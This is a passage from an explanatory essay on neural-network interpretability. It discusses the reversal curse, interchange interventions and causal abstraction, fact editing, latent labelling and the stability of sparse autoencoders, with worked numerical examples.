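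The models often answered questions with negation incorrectly, even though Zhou and colleagues found internal components that handled negation correctly. Attention in the late layers overrode these components by promoting simple shortcuts, and switching off the attention components responsible greatly improved the answers. In contrast, Li and Webb's models with 100 tokens answered correctly without relying on the variable that researchers had looked for. A model's answers alone therefore don't establish whether the relation exists inside it.

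### The reversal curse

If a database records that Mary Stone is Tom Smith's wife, a user can find Mary Stone's husband from the same entry. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Reversal Curse* that language models trained on facts in one direction fail to learn them in the other. According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), Berglund's team trained models on sentences about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When given the description and asked for the name, the models were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

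The test is fair only if the original statement implies the reversed one. "Rex is a dog" doesn't imply that a dog is always Rex. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines reversal by a proper inverse relation, such as "husband of" for "wife of", rather than by swapping the words around "is". Berglund and colleagues' test meets this standard because each of their descriptions applied to only one person.

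The training method strongly affects how well a model answers reversed questions. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), a model called GLM, whose training included filling in gaps, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions. They argue that more data alone won't remove the problem, because many facts are rare and may appear in the training text in only one direction.

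Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, asked whether ordinary transformers can learn reversal at all. They invented people and six pairs of opposite relations. For one group of people, the training data contained every fact in both directions. For a second group, it contained each fact in only one direction, and they tested the other direction.

When each person and relation had its own vector, the transformers' best checkpoints had a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.975, where 1 means the right answer always came first and 0.5 means it always came second. Wang and Sun then gave every person a first and last name, with each name shared by ten people. With these names, standard transformers got 0.0% right. The networks could learn the rule of reversal when they were given discrete items to apply it to, but failed when they had to form those items from names.

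They suggest two causes, one of which is inconsistency. The network represents Mary in its early layers when it reads her name and again in its late layers when it predicts her name, but training doesn't connect the two representations. In terms of the four demands, the network fails to re-identify Mary.

The other is entanglement. Suppose a layer forms the vector a for one person from units with activations α, and the vector b for another from the same units with activations β. With a step size of η, one training step that reduces the loss L changes a by:

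$$\Delta a \;=\; -\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^2\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\;-\;\eta\,(\alpha\cdot\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The first term is the correction for a, and the second is part of the correction for b. If α is (1, 1, 0) and β is (0, 1, 1), the first term has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1. Learning about one person changes what the network has stored about the other, as learning about chimpanzees did for gorillas in Hinton and colleagues' example. The overlap in that example reflected a real similarity between the apes, but the two people's representations may overlap only because both are called Smith.

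To test these explanations, Wang and Sun changed the training so that the network predicted the next concept's vector instead of the next word. The network then learned reversal, but less well when more people shared a name or when it had more layers. Adding a layer that gives each full name nearly its own units improved the results considerably. The layer didn't help without the changed training, which suggests that entanglement is not the whole problem.

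The experiments are good evidence that separate, consistent items make reversal easier to learn, but weaker evidence about what causes the reversal curse in real language models. Wang and Sun had to specify where in the network the concept vectors were, and their special layer assumes that each name refers to only one person and each person has only one name.

A model can also pass the test without storing the fact as a single item. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) examined models that had learned to answer reversed questions through training to predict hidden words. The models succeeded only if training had explicitly made them predict the first entity in a fact from the second. Measurements of their internal vectors suggested that they stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, a model could store "Tom's wife is Mary" without storing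 "Mary's husband is Tom", though a person who knows one normally knows the other.

These studies compare training methods, so they don't show how often the largest models of 2026 still fail on facts from their training data. A well-known fact may appear in both directions in such a model's training data, so a correct answer about it wouldn't show whether the model stored one fact or two.

Models can look up facts within a prompt in both directions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues asked their models both what a person loves and who loves a certain food. The models retrieved the answers either way, but relied more on the pointer when the prompt gave the answer before the item mentioned in the question. A model may therefore be able to name Mary Stone's husband when the sentence about Tom's wife is in its prompt, but not when that sentence appeared only in its training data.

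## Whether intervening on a network settles what its features are

The experiments on binding and variables relied on patching activations and checking whether the model's answer changed as predicted. One could use this test to define a feature as anything that someone can change on its own with the predicted effect. This definition excludes the first unit of network K, which is active for dogs but has no effect on the output. However, it may not pick out only one set of features in each network.

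### Copying a value from another input

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) explains the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first and then add z. Suppose a researcher thinks that the network does the same, and that a certain group of units in a middle layer holds x + y. The test has three steps:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (1, 2, 3). The output is 6.
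2. Run it on a source input, such as (4, 6, 9), and record the activations of the group.
3. Run it on the base input again, but replace the group's activations with the recorded ones.

If the hypothesis is right, the network now has 10 where it had 3, and it still adds the base input's z, so the output should be 13. Rival hypotheses predict other outputs:

| What the group holds | Value copied from the source | Added from the base | Predicted output |
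|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| x + z | 13 | 2 | 15 |
| y + z | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| x + y + z | 19 | nothing | 19 |
| x alone | 4 | 2 + 3 | 9 |
| nothing that affects the output | none | 1 + 2 + 3 | 6 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) compares hypotheses like these for GPT-2 small, because different layers may be at different stages of computing the sum.

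This kind of patching is called an interchange intervention. The researcher makes the same replacement in the network and in the hypothesised algorithm, then compares the two outputs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs match. It can be low even if the network makes no mistakes. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that gives the right output for all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs. The hypothesised algorithm has two internal variables, with 16 pairs of base and source inputs for each. The network's output differs from the algorithm's in 6 of these 32 cases, so its accuracy is 81.25%.

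If the network and the algorithm agree under all the corresponding interventions, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone isn't enough to tell where the network represents each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, gives each variable its own units, with no overlap.

Most features don't have their own units, so researchers first apply an alignment map, an invertible function that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates. In network F, for example, where each unit mixed colour with shape, a 45-degree rotation gives one coordinate for colour and one for shape. Researchers then exchange some of the new coordinates and convert the result back. One method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the map until the network's outputs match the algorithm's. It normally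 allows only rotations and reflections.

### Alignment maps that do the computing

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any algorithm passes the test if the alignment map can be any invertible function.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose x, y and z are digits from 1 to 9, and our network has already added all three by the middle layer. One unit holds the total, which the network outputs. Another unit holds the three digits side by side as a single number, and nothing later reads it. The layer holds (6, 123) for the base input and (19, 469) for the source, so neither unit holds x + y. Now take an alignment map that subtracts the last digit of the second number from the first number:

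$$(6,\,123)\to(3,\,123)\qquad(19,\,469)\to(10,\,469)$$

The first coordinate now equals x + y. Copying it from the source into the base gives (10, 123). We convert back by adding the last digit, which gives (13, 123), and the network outputs 13. The hypothesis gets a perfect score for every pair of inputs, even though the alignment map adds z to x + y and the network has no separate step that does so. If the map subtracted the middle digit instead, the hypothesis that the same network stores x + z would also get a perfect score.

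The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network performs the task correctly.

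Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, provided that researchers copy only values that some input can produce. The second assumption means that each layer contains enough information to work out the whole input, as the number 123 did. Sutter and colleagues prove that it holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, ignoring computer rounding. The third assumption can fail for some language models, though Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

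The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so the researchers also tried to learn such maps. In one task, a network receives two pairs of items and has to answer "same" if both pairs match or neither does, and "different" if only one does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives an example of an intervention on this task. The base input is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, so only the first pair matches and the answer is "different". The source input begins with a square and a triangle, which don't match. If we copy the result of that comparison into the base, neither pair counts as matching, and the answer changes to "same".

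With rotations, the algorithm with two separate comparisons fitted the network's early layers much better than its last hidden layer, but with flexible nonlinear maps it fitted every layer almost perfectly. A flexible map scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

A further experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which intermediate results each network had been trained to store. The networks had to decide whether "(p and q) or (q and r)" is true, where p, q and r are comparisons between pairs of items. This formula is equivalent to "q and (p or r)". One network was trained to store the intermediate results of the first formula, and another to store those of the second. With rotations, each network scored almost perfectly on its own formula and only about 0.75 or 0.65 on the other. With nonlinear maps, the difference almost disappeared, so these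 maps hid a real distinction that rotations could detect.

The results were similar for language models. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one variable, which records whether the two names recur in the same order or in reverse. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task. With nonlinear maps, however, the algorithm perfectly fitted randomly initialised models of every size, even though those models don't satisfy the fifth assumption.

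The researchers found no good map for one hypothesis about the comparison task, that the network simply stores the first item, and scores never rose much above 50%. When they trained the nonlinear map on only 1,000 examples, it scored over 99% on them, so it could memorise a fit but not learn one for the full data. A low score may therefore mean that the map was too weak or badly trained, not that the network lacks the variable.

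### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even without flexible maps, different explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check a huge number of explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes whether exactly one of two switches is on, the same task as networks C and D. C and D reached the answer in different ways, and Méloux and colleagues asked whether the usual tests could determine which way a single network uses.

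They tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the right answers with everything else removed, and then labeled each unit in it with a logical operation such as "and" or "or". In the second, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of units that pass every interchange intervention.

| Strategy | What they found in the example network |
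|---|---|
| circuit first | 85 perfect circuits, with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each (45,543 in total) |
| algorithm first | 159 perfect placements, for only two candidate algorithms |

The first unit of network D shows where many of these labellings can come from. Its value is 0 if both switches are off, 1 if one is on and 2 if both are on. If we call any value above 0.5 "true", the unit computes "or". If we call only values above 1.5 "true", it computes "and". Both labels fit the unit's values perfectly, but the simplest description is that it counts how many switches are on, and a yes-or-no label can't express that count.

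The explanations therefore differ less about what the network represents than the large numbers suggest. Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units. A network may well hold the same value in several places, as a program may keep copies of customer_age. But different algorithms also passed the interchange test, which is a more serious problem because they imply that different variables exist.

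Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. These figures exclude networks for which the search found no explanation.

Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of rival explanations, at least up to four tasks. Language models perform many tasks with the same units, so they may allow fewer than these networks do. But Méloux and colleagues found no sign that size by itself solves the problem. They trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

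They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would help, since it is hard to justify rejecting a completely different algorithm because it needs one more unit. They also ask whether we need a unique explanation, since someone who only wants to predict or control a network could accept several.

### Restricting the map

The obvious reply to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only rotations, which can't extract the last digit of a number. Rotations distinguished the two formulas. In the largest Pythia model, their score also rose during training, roughly as the model's own performance improved, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start.

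But this restriction assumes the linear representation hypothesis, so we can't use the result as evidence that networks store variables linearly. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a rotation may miss it. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards rotations in the Pythia experiment but say they can't justify this formally. Rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even they may have learned part of the task.

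In practice, assuming that networks represent variables linearly may exclude few cases. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody then knew of a variable that a pretrained large language model represented nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences did represent variables this way. The circular representations of days and months aren't exceptions, because a rotation can isolate the plane that contains each circle.

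Intervening on rotated coordinates can still give misleading results. Suppose three units hold x, y and z separately, and the next layer adds them. We can rotate the first two so that, apart from scale, the new coordinates are x + y and x − y. For the base input (1, 2, 3), the coordinates are (3, −1, 3). If we replace the first with the value of x + y from a source input where that sum is 10, they become (10, −1, 3), which converts back to (4.5, 5.5, 3). The output is 13, the same as if the network stored x + y and we had changed it to 10. Other rotations give matching results for x + z and y + z, though the network never adds any two of the numbers before the third.

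A rotation can even create an effect that the network doesn't normally have. Suppose the first of two units affects the output but is always 0 for ordinary texts. The second unit is 1 for texts about dogs and −1 for texts about cats, but nothing reads it. The vectors are then (0, 1) for dogs and (0, −1) for cats. If we exchange only the part that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1), the dog vector becomes:

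$$(0,\,1)-(1,\,1)=(-1,\,0)$$

The first unit is now −1, so the output changes. A researcher might conclude that the diagonal is the network's feature for dogs and cats, but in ordinary use the difference between them has no effect. Critics call such results interpretability illusions. *Parasite Features* (2026) warns of a similar error, in which a map combines a unit that has no effect with the direction that carries grammatical number. Defenders of the method reply that the direction still lets someone predict and control the output. That is true, and it makes the direction useful for changing the network, but the network itself does not necessarily use it.

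### Requiring the map to work on new inputs

Another reply is that a map which only memorises its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues tested this in the task about Juana and Kristi by training the map on one set of names and testing it on a completely different set. For the 410-million-parameter model with random weights, they could no longer find a fit, even with nonlinear maps. For the trained model, nonlinear maps still fitted perfectly and rotations fitted reasonably well.

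This is the best practical answer to the theorem, because the new names separated a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. The earlier test also used new sentences, but with familiar names, and the random models passed it. So the new inputs have to differ in the right way, and researchers may not know in advance which differences matter.

Success on new inputs also doesn't rule out a map that computes the variable by a general rule. The map that subtracted the last digit works for all 729 inputs, including any that a researcher set aside for testing. Requiring generalisation and restricting the map are more useful together, because the first excludes memorised maps and the second excludes some maps that compute the variable.

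### Saying exactly what an intervention supports

A third reply is to keep the tests and claim less. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three kinds of claim, using the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

- An association: certain activations predict whether the model will refuse.
- An intervention: changing those activations changes how often it refuses, for the prompts tested.
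- A counterfactual: on this particular prompt, which the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse.

In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that readers could take as a stronger claim than the evidence supported. A common example is a paper saying that a patching experiment found "the" circuit for a behaviour. Patching shows that changing a component is enough to change the output, but not that the component is the only one with this effect, or that it is necessary, since another pathway might produce the same behaviour.

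Counterfactual claims about networks are easier to test than those in most sciences. A researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time, but nobody can give a patient a drug and a placebo at the same moment. It is still hard to say what the changed activation represents and what else should stay fixed.

Joshi and colleagues recommend stating which explanations fit the evidence equally well and asking whether the differences between them matter for the task. To classify texts, a researcher can accept any invertible linear transformation of the true features, since it preserves flat boundaries. To steer a model towards a broad concept, knowing which group of dimensions the concept occupies may be enough, but editing one item of knowledge requires knowing the individual features.

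In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network's internal computation is itself an explanation of its behaviour. They say researchers should try to match that computation step by step, not only reproduce the network's outputs or gain useful control over it. This gives the search for features a definite target. But we need a map between explanations and activation vectors to say that a step in one matches the other, so we still have to decide which maps to allow.

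### Editing one fact

In 1990, Ramsey and colleagues judged whether beliefs were discrete by whether one could change while the others stayed the same. Fact editing applies this test more directly than the comparison of Networks A and B, because researchers alter the weights of an existing language model to change one thing it "knows", such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated one layer's weight matrix **W** as a memory that turns a vector for a subject, **k**, into a vector for what the model recalls about it, **v**. If **k** has length 1, the simplest edit that makes the layer return a new vector **v**′ is:

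$$\mathbf{W}'=\mathbf{W}+(\mathbf{v}'-\mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{k}^{\top}$$

For any other subject, with vector **m**, the same edit changes the result by (**k** · **m**)(**v**′ − **v**). If the Eiffel Tower's vector is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), the Louvre's result changes by 60% as much as the Eiffel Tower's. Meng and colleagues used a more careful version that keeps these side effects small on average. The edited models usually gave the new answer, and often did so when the question was reworded.

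Later tests were less favourable. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that some edits revert when someone paraphrases the question, and that edits don't combine reliably. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures in Large Language Models*, found side effects that the standard tests had missed, which appeared when the prompt mentioned the edited fact before asking about something else. On the 1990 test, this spillover counts against discrete beliefs, because changing one fact altered the model's answers about others.

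Edits can also change too little. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), Cohen and colleagues tested whether editing one fact also changed the facts that depend on it. An edit that gives a man another son, for example, should also give his daughter another brother. The editing methods often failed to make these further changes, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better.

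An edited fact can be discrete even if the network fails to update the facts it implies. If a shop's database stores a customer's age and date of birth separately, a clerk can correct the date and leave the wrong age in place. Both entries are discrete, but nothing enforces the relationship between them. The network's failure is therefore evidence against logical relationships between facts. Evidence against their separability would be an edit that also changed unrelated facts.

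Meng and colleagues used a kind of patching to choose where to edit. They added noise to the subject's vectors until the model lost the answer, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought the answer back. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers that seemed not to store the fact.

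A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the researcher has found the original fact. Someone could make the shop's software display a new age for one customer by adding a rule at the end of the program, without finding address 4096. An edit to a network might likewise override the old fact without removing it. All these experiments used models from before 2025, so they don't show how well researchers could edit the largest models of 2026.

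### Control without a unique feature

If a change to a network has the predicted effect on new inputs and little effect on anything else, the researcher has found an address in the practical sense. Binding vectors meet this standard in short texts. Such evidence refutes the claim that distributed storage always prevents separate control. This holds even if the explanation isn't unique, just as a light with two switches can be controlled from either one.

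A feature's identity depends on more than what it controls. Interventions mainly test its causal role, the third identity criterion, and only for the inputs and values that the researcher tried. They may not determine which direction represents the feature, as when several rotations passed the test in the network that adds three numbers. They may also fail to determine which property the feature represents. If the photographs show grass exactly when they show dogs, swapping the first unit's values between photographs has the same effect in classifier H, where the unit represents dogs, as in classifier L, where it represents grass.

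## What stable and nameable features would require

A researcher who can control a network by changing one direction may still be unable to find that direction in another training run, or to say what it represents. These are separate problems. If someone reverse engineering the shop's software wrongly labels the number at address 4096 "loyalty points", there is still one variable there, and they can find it again. Conversely, "the text is in French" is a clear label even if every SAE gives it a different latent.

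### How latents get their names

Language models usually write the labels for latents from texts that activate them, and any finite set of texts fits more than one label. Suppose a latent responds to "coff", which appears in both "coffee" and "coffin", and "coffee" is fifty times as common as "coffin". The chance that twenty random examples all contain "coffee" is (50/51)²⁰, or about 67%. The label "references to coffee" would then fit every example. It would also predict the latent's activity well on new texts, because only one in 51 of the texts that activate the latent would contain "coffin" instead.

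Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, found a latent like this in layer 29 of Llama 3.1 8B. Its label was "references to coffee", but it also responded to "coffin". Given a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model normally went on to write about a coffin. When they strongly suppressed the latent, the model used other words instead of "coffin", such as "casket".

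The texts that activate this latent and the effect of changing it both involve the same few letters, so it could well be a discrete feature with the wrong name. The wrong name matters because someone who suppressed the latent to stop the model discussing coffins would only remove a word, and the model could still discuss the subject.

Other labels failed in different ways. A latent for "Morocco" responded to "morsel" and "morals". One for drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" by itself. One for climate change was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

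Latents were also hard to tell apart by their labels. Five latents in layer 18 had labels about coffee, so Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to match each label. Only two of the five sets activated their own latent more than the other four, and random guessing would get one right on average. Three latents in different layers had the same label, "references to coffee", but responded to different words and changed the model's output differently.

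The study used hand-picked examples, so it didn't measure how often labels fail, and some labels did work. One coffee latent responded to German and Japanese translations of an English text about coffee, and strengthening it changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee. The failures show that a plausible label still needs to be tested, and that the texts used to write it are a poor test.

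### What makes a name right

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a concept:

1. Coactivation: the part is active when the input contains instances of the concept.
2. Functional role: removing or changing the part removes or changes what the concept does in the model's predictions.

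Part of a network represents addition, for example, if it is active whenever the network adds and the network can no longer solve ordinary addition problems without it. A concept is a human concept if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.

Both conditions are too easy to meet as stated. A unit that is always active is active for every instance of every concept, and removing a whole layer would stop a network from doing addition, but also from doing everything else. The part should therefore also be selective. It should be inactive when the concept is absent, and changing it should not affect other abilities. The "coff" latent, for example, does not count as a representation of coffee because it is also active for coffins.

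Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some human concepts and some that people don't use, such as texture patterns that help classify images. If so, some features may have no short name, even if we can find them reliably. A researcher could still give such a feature a number and describe what activates it and what it does.

### Names from the model's own vocabulary

One way to avoid labels written from examples is to ask which words a representation makes the model more likely to say. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, they measure how a small change to one token's activation vector, h, would change the final vectors for that token and later ones. They then average the effects over a thousand prompts:

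$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

Here t is the position of the changed token and t′ is the same position or a later one. Combining this matrix with the model's output weights gives a direction, called a lens vector, for each token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation vector along the lens vector for "French" makes the model more likely, on average, to output "French" at some point.

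The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was prominent among the lens readings just before the answer, and the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced the soccer component of the activations with a rugby component of equal size, the model answered "Rugby".

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the average activation for a concept into a combination of 16 lens vectors and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. Yet swapping it for another concept's lens part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder, when both changes were scaled to the same size.

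This is good evidence that the model's reports depend on a small, identifiable part of its activations. The names are also less arbitrary than ordinary labels, because they come from measured effects on the model's words. However, the method links lens vectors to words by construction, so the comparison with the remainder is more informative than that link.

The lens doesn't give a complete list of named features. Each vector belongs to a single token, and that token may be ambiguous. "French" could refer to a language, a nationality or a style of cooking. There are also more lens vectors than dimensions, so an activation vector has no unique description in terms of them. The researchers choose a description that uses only a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, and call that limit somewhat arbitrary. Together, the chosen vectors account for at most 10% of the variance in any layer's activations.

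A model can also use a property without the property's name appearing among the lens readings. Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage set in the past in a suitable tense, but "past" was not among the top readings. When the model was instead asked when the events took place, "past" did appear as it read the same passage. A model might likewise continue a French text in French without the word "French" appearing in the readings.

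Anthropic, which develops Claude, reports in a companion post that when researchers prevented the model from using these representations, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its more complex abilities. Anthropic also reports that once the representation of "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Such a representation is closer than a label alone to the reusable constituent that premise 4 says networks lack. These results don't show that every concept works this way, or that someone could find the same representation without starting from the word.

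### Training SAEs to agree

Researchers have also tried to make independent runs of a method more likely to find the same features. Agreement between runs counts as discovery if it comes from something in the network, but if the method would have produced the same agreement anyway, it has imposed the feature.

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) restricts each direction in the dictionary to a weighted average of fixed points taken from the data. For example, if the points are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the dictionary can contain (0.5, 1.5) but not (2, 2). A relaxed version allows small departures. On photographs of rabbits, it found separate latents for ears, faces and paws.

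Archetypal SAEs from different runs had seemed unusually similar, but Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that every run started from the same dictionary. They trained SAEs on a vision model, DINOv2, and a language model, Pythia-160m, with and without this advantage:

| Type of SAE | Starting dictionary | Distance between runs, vision | Distance between runs, language | Reconstruction score, language |
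|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | random | 0.433 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| archetypal | shared | 0.243 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| ordinary | shared | 0.068 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

A distance of 0 means identical dictionaries, and a reconstruction score of 1 is perfect. Ordinary SAEs that started from the same dictionary agreed more closely than archetypal ones and reconstructed the activations better. When archetypal SAEs started from different dictionaries, the distance between them fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 during training, while ordinary SAEs reached 0.17. These tests cover one class of images and one layer of a small language model, but they suggest that the archetypal method mostly imposed the agreement between its dictionaries. Agreement at the end of training, which Brzozowski and Chung call "stability", is evidence of discovery only if the runs started apart and came together, which they call "stabilization".

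Cosine similarity can exaggerate agreement between activations if their average is large. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but after we subtract their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions. In Pythia, the average similarity between the fixed points fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after this correction.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) also propose a different remedy in *Aligned Training*, where they require the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction to be 1. The latent for French in the earlier example meets this condition, since (0, 1.25) · (0.6, 0.8) = 1. If the decoder adds one unit of "French" to a vector, the encoder's reading for French rises by exactly one. In ordinary SAEs, the dot product is close to zero for many latents, and these tend to be harder to interpret. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*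 reports a similar split between latents whose encoder and decoder directions agree and those whose directions don't.

Aligned SAEs agreed more across seeds and usually reconstructed activations better. In standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents, about 20% of the latents were never active, and alignment reduced that share almost to zero. The method adds no settings to tune, but Brzozowski and Chung tested it on only two models. The constraint links how an SAE reads a feature to how it writes it, without specifying which features the SAE learns. The improved agreement is therefore better evidence of discovery than agreement produced by a shared starting dictionary would be.

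Another approach orders the dictionary's latents. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) train an SAE to reconstruct activations from its first latent, its first two, its first three, and so on. The most useful latents should then come first in every run. They offer a proof that, when the data have a unique sparse dictionary, this training recovers both the features and their order, from most to least common.

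As stated, the theorem seems to need another assumption about the size of the features' values. Suppose one feature has a value of 1 in half of all texts, and another, at right angles to it, has a value of 10 in a tenth of them. If the SAE keeps only the common feature, the average squared error is 0.1 × 100 = 10. If it keeps only the rare one, the error is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so training would put the rare feature first.

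In artificial data with 100 features whose values all came from the same distribution, the ordered SAE's directions had an average similarity of 0.81 to the true ones, compared with 0.48 for an ordinary SAE. In Gemma-2 2B, the order was more consistent across seeds than in SAEs that put latents into a few ordered groups, and the earliest latents agreed better. But average agreement over all 4,096 latents was lower, and reconstruction was slightly worse. The method imposes the order, but the network's activations determine which features come early.

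Starting a new SAE from pooled latents that recurred across many earlier runs also gives it a chosen starting point. But because those runs were independent, the evidence of discovery comes from them and not from the new SAE's agreement with the pooled latents.

### One dictionary for several models

Universal SAEs, like crosscoders, learn one list of latents for several models. A universal SAE encodes one model's activation vector into latents and is trained to use those latents to reconstruct every model's vector for the same input. Either method gives a researcher a latent's counterpart in another model, but that counterpart may be an artifact of the training.

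Suppose model A has a single feature for French, while model B has separate features for French poems and French manuals. B's activation vectors are (2, 0) for the poems, (0, 2) for the manuals and (0, 0) for everything else. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the best direction in B for A's French latent is the average of the first two vectors, (1, 1). The shared dictionary would then list French as a feature of both models, though no text gives B the vector (1, 1).

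Shared dictionaries are therefore useful for suggesting counterparts, but they partly impose the correspondence. A researcher can check this correspondence by training a second dictionary, an SAE on model B alone. Ronge and colleagues add that a crosscoder, which can also link the layers of one model, doesn't prevent two latents from having the same label but behaving differently.

### Subspaces and weights

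If separate runs find the same plane but divide it differently, we could treat the plane as the feature. *PhysSAE* (2026), a study of networks that solve equations from physics, reports an average similarity of about 0.35 between latents from different SAE seeds and interprets this as a sign that the SAEs give different but equally valid descriptions. But its measure of how localised causal effects are was stable across networks trained from different seeds. So some facts about a network can be repeatable even if individual latents are not.

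Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents in one SAE from their directions alone, and it worked almost as well on SAEs trained from other seeds. Unstable latents therefore tend to lie in similar parts of the space. Since the SAEs started from different random values, this counts as discovery, but only of a region. A region that holds information about many spellings has no short name, and changing all of it could affect many words at once. It may still be possible to find individual directions within such a region. In their artificial data, Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered the original directions within a plane by grouping examples in which just one unstable latent was active.

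Another option is to decompose the weights instead of the activations. The aim is to find a set of simpler matrices that add up to the network's own weights, with only a few of them needed for any one input. Suppose a layer passes on (1, 0) for French texts and (0, 1) for texts about dogs. Its weights could be split like this:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

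A text that is in French but not about dogs needs only the first part, and a text that is about dogs but not in French needs only the second. The matrix for "Ann loves Bob" had the same four numbers, and it could also be split into two matrices with entries such as 0.36 and 0.48. That split would be just as exact here, but every text would need both parts. Preferring fewer parts per input therefore selects the first split, just as sparsity can select a dictionary.

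This method is tied closely to the network, because the parts must add up to its actual weights. It can discover separate operations if the network has them, but the preference for few parts comes from the researcher. The search has to cover both the weights and many inputs, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Since the parts are operations, someone still has to work out what each is for and match it with a part of another network.

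### Building discreteness in

Researchers can also design networks to have separate parts from the start. In a weight-sparse transformer, training forces most of the weights to zero, so each unit affects few others and its role is easier to trace. The design keeps the connections simple, but training still determines what the units represent. The drawback is that a network of a given size has fewer connections to compute with.

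A discrete codebook replaces a layer's activation vector with the closest entry, or a few entries, from a learned list. If the list contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the vector (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0). Each entry is identical every time it occurs, and a researcher can refer to it by its number, but the codebook doesn't supply a name for it. The rounding also loses information, and another training run may learn a different list, so entries need not match across networks.

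Researchers can also impose names by training a layer on labelled concepts. People choose a list of concepts and label examples, one unit learns to predict each label, and later layers use only those units. If French is on the list, every network trained this way has a unit for French in a known place. This method requires many labels, and the network can use only the concepts on the list.

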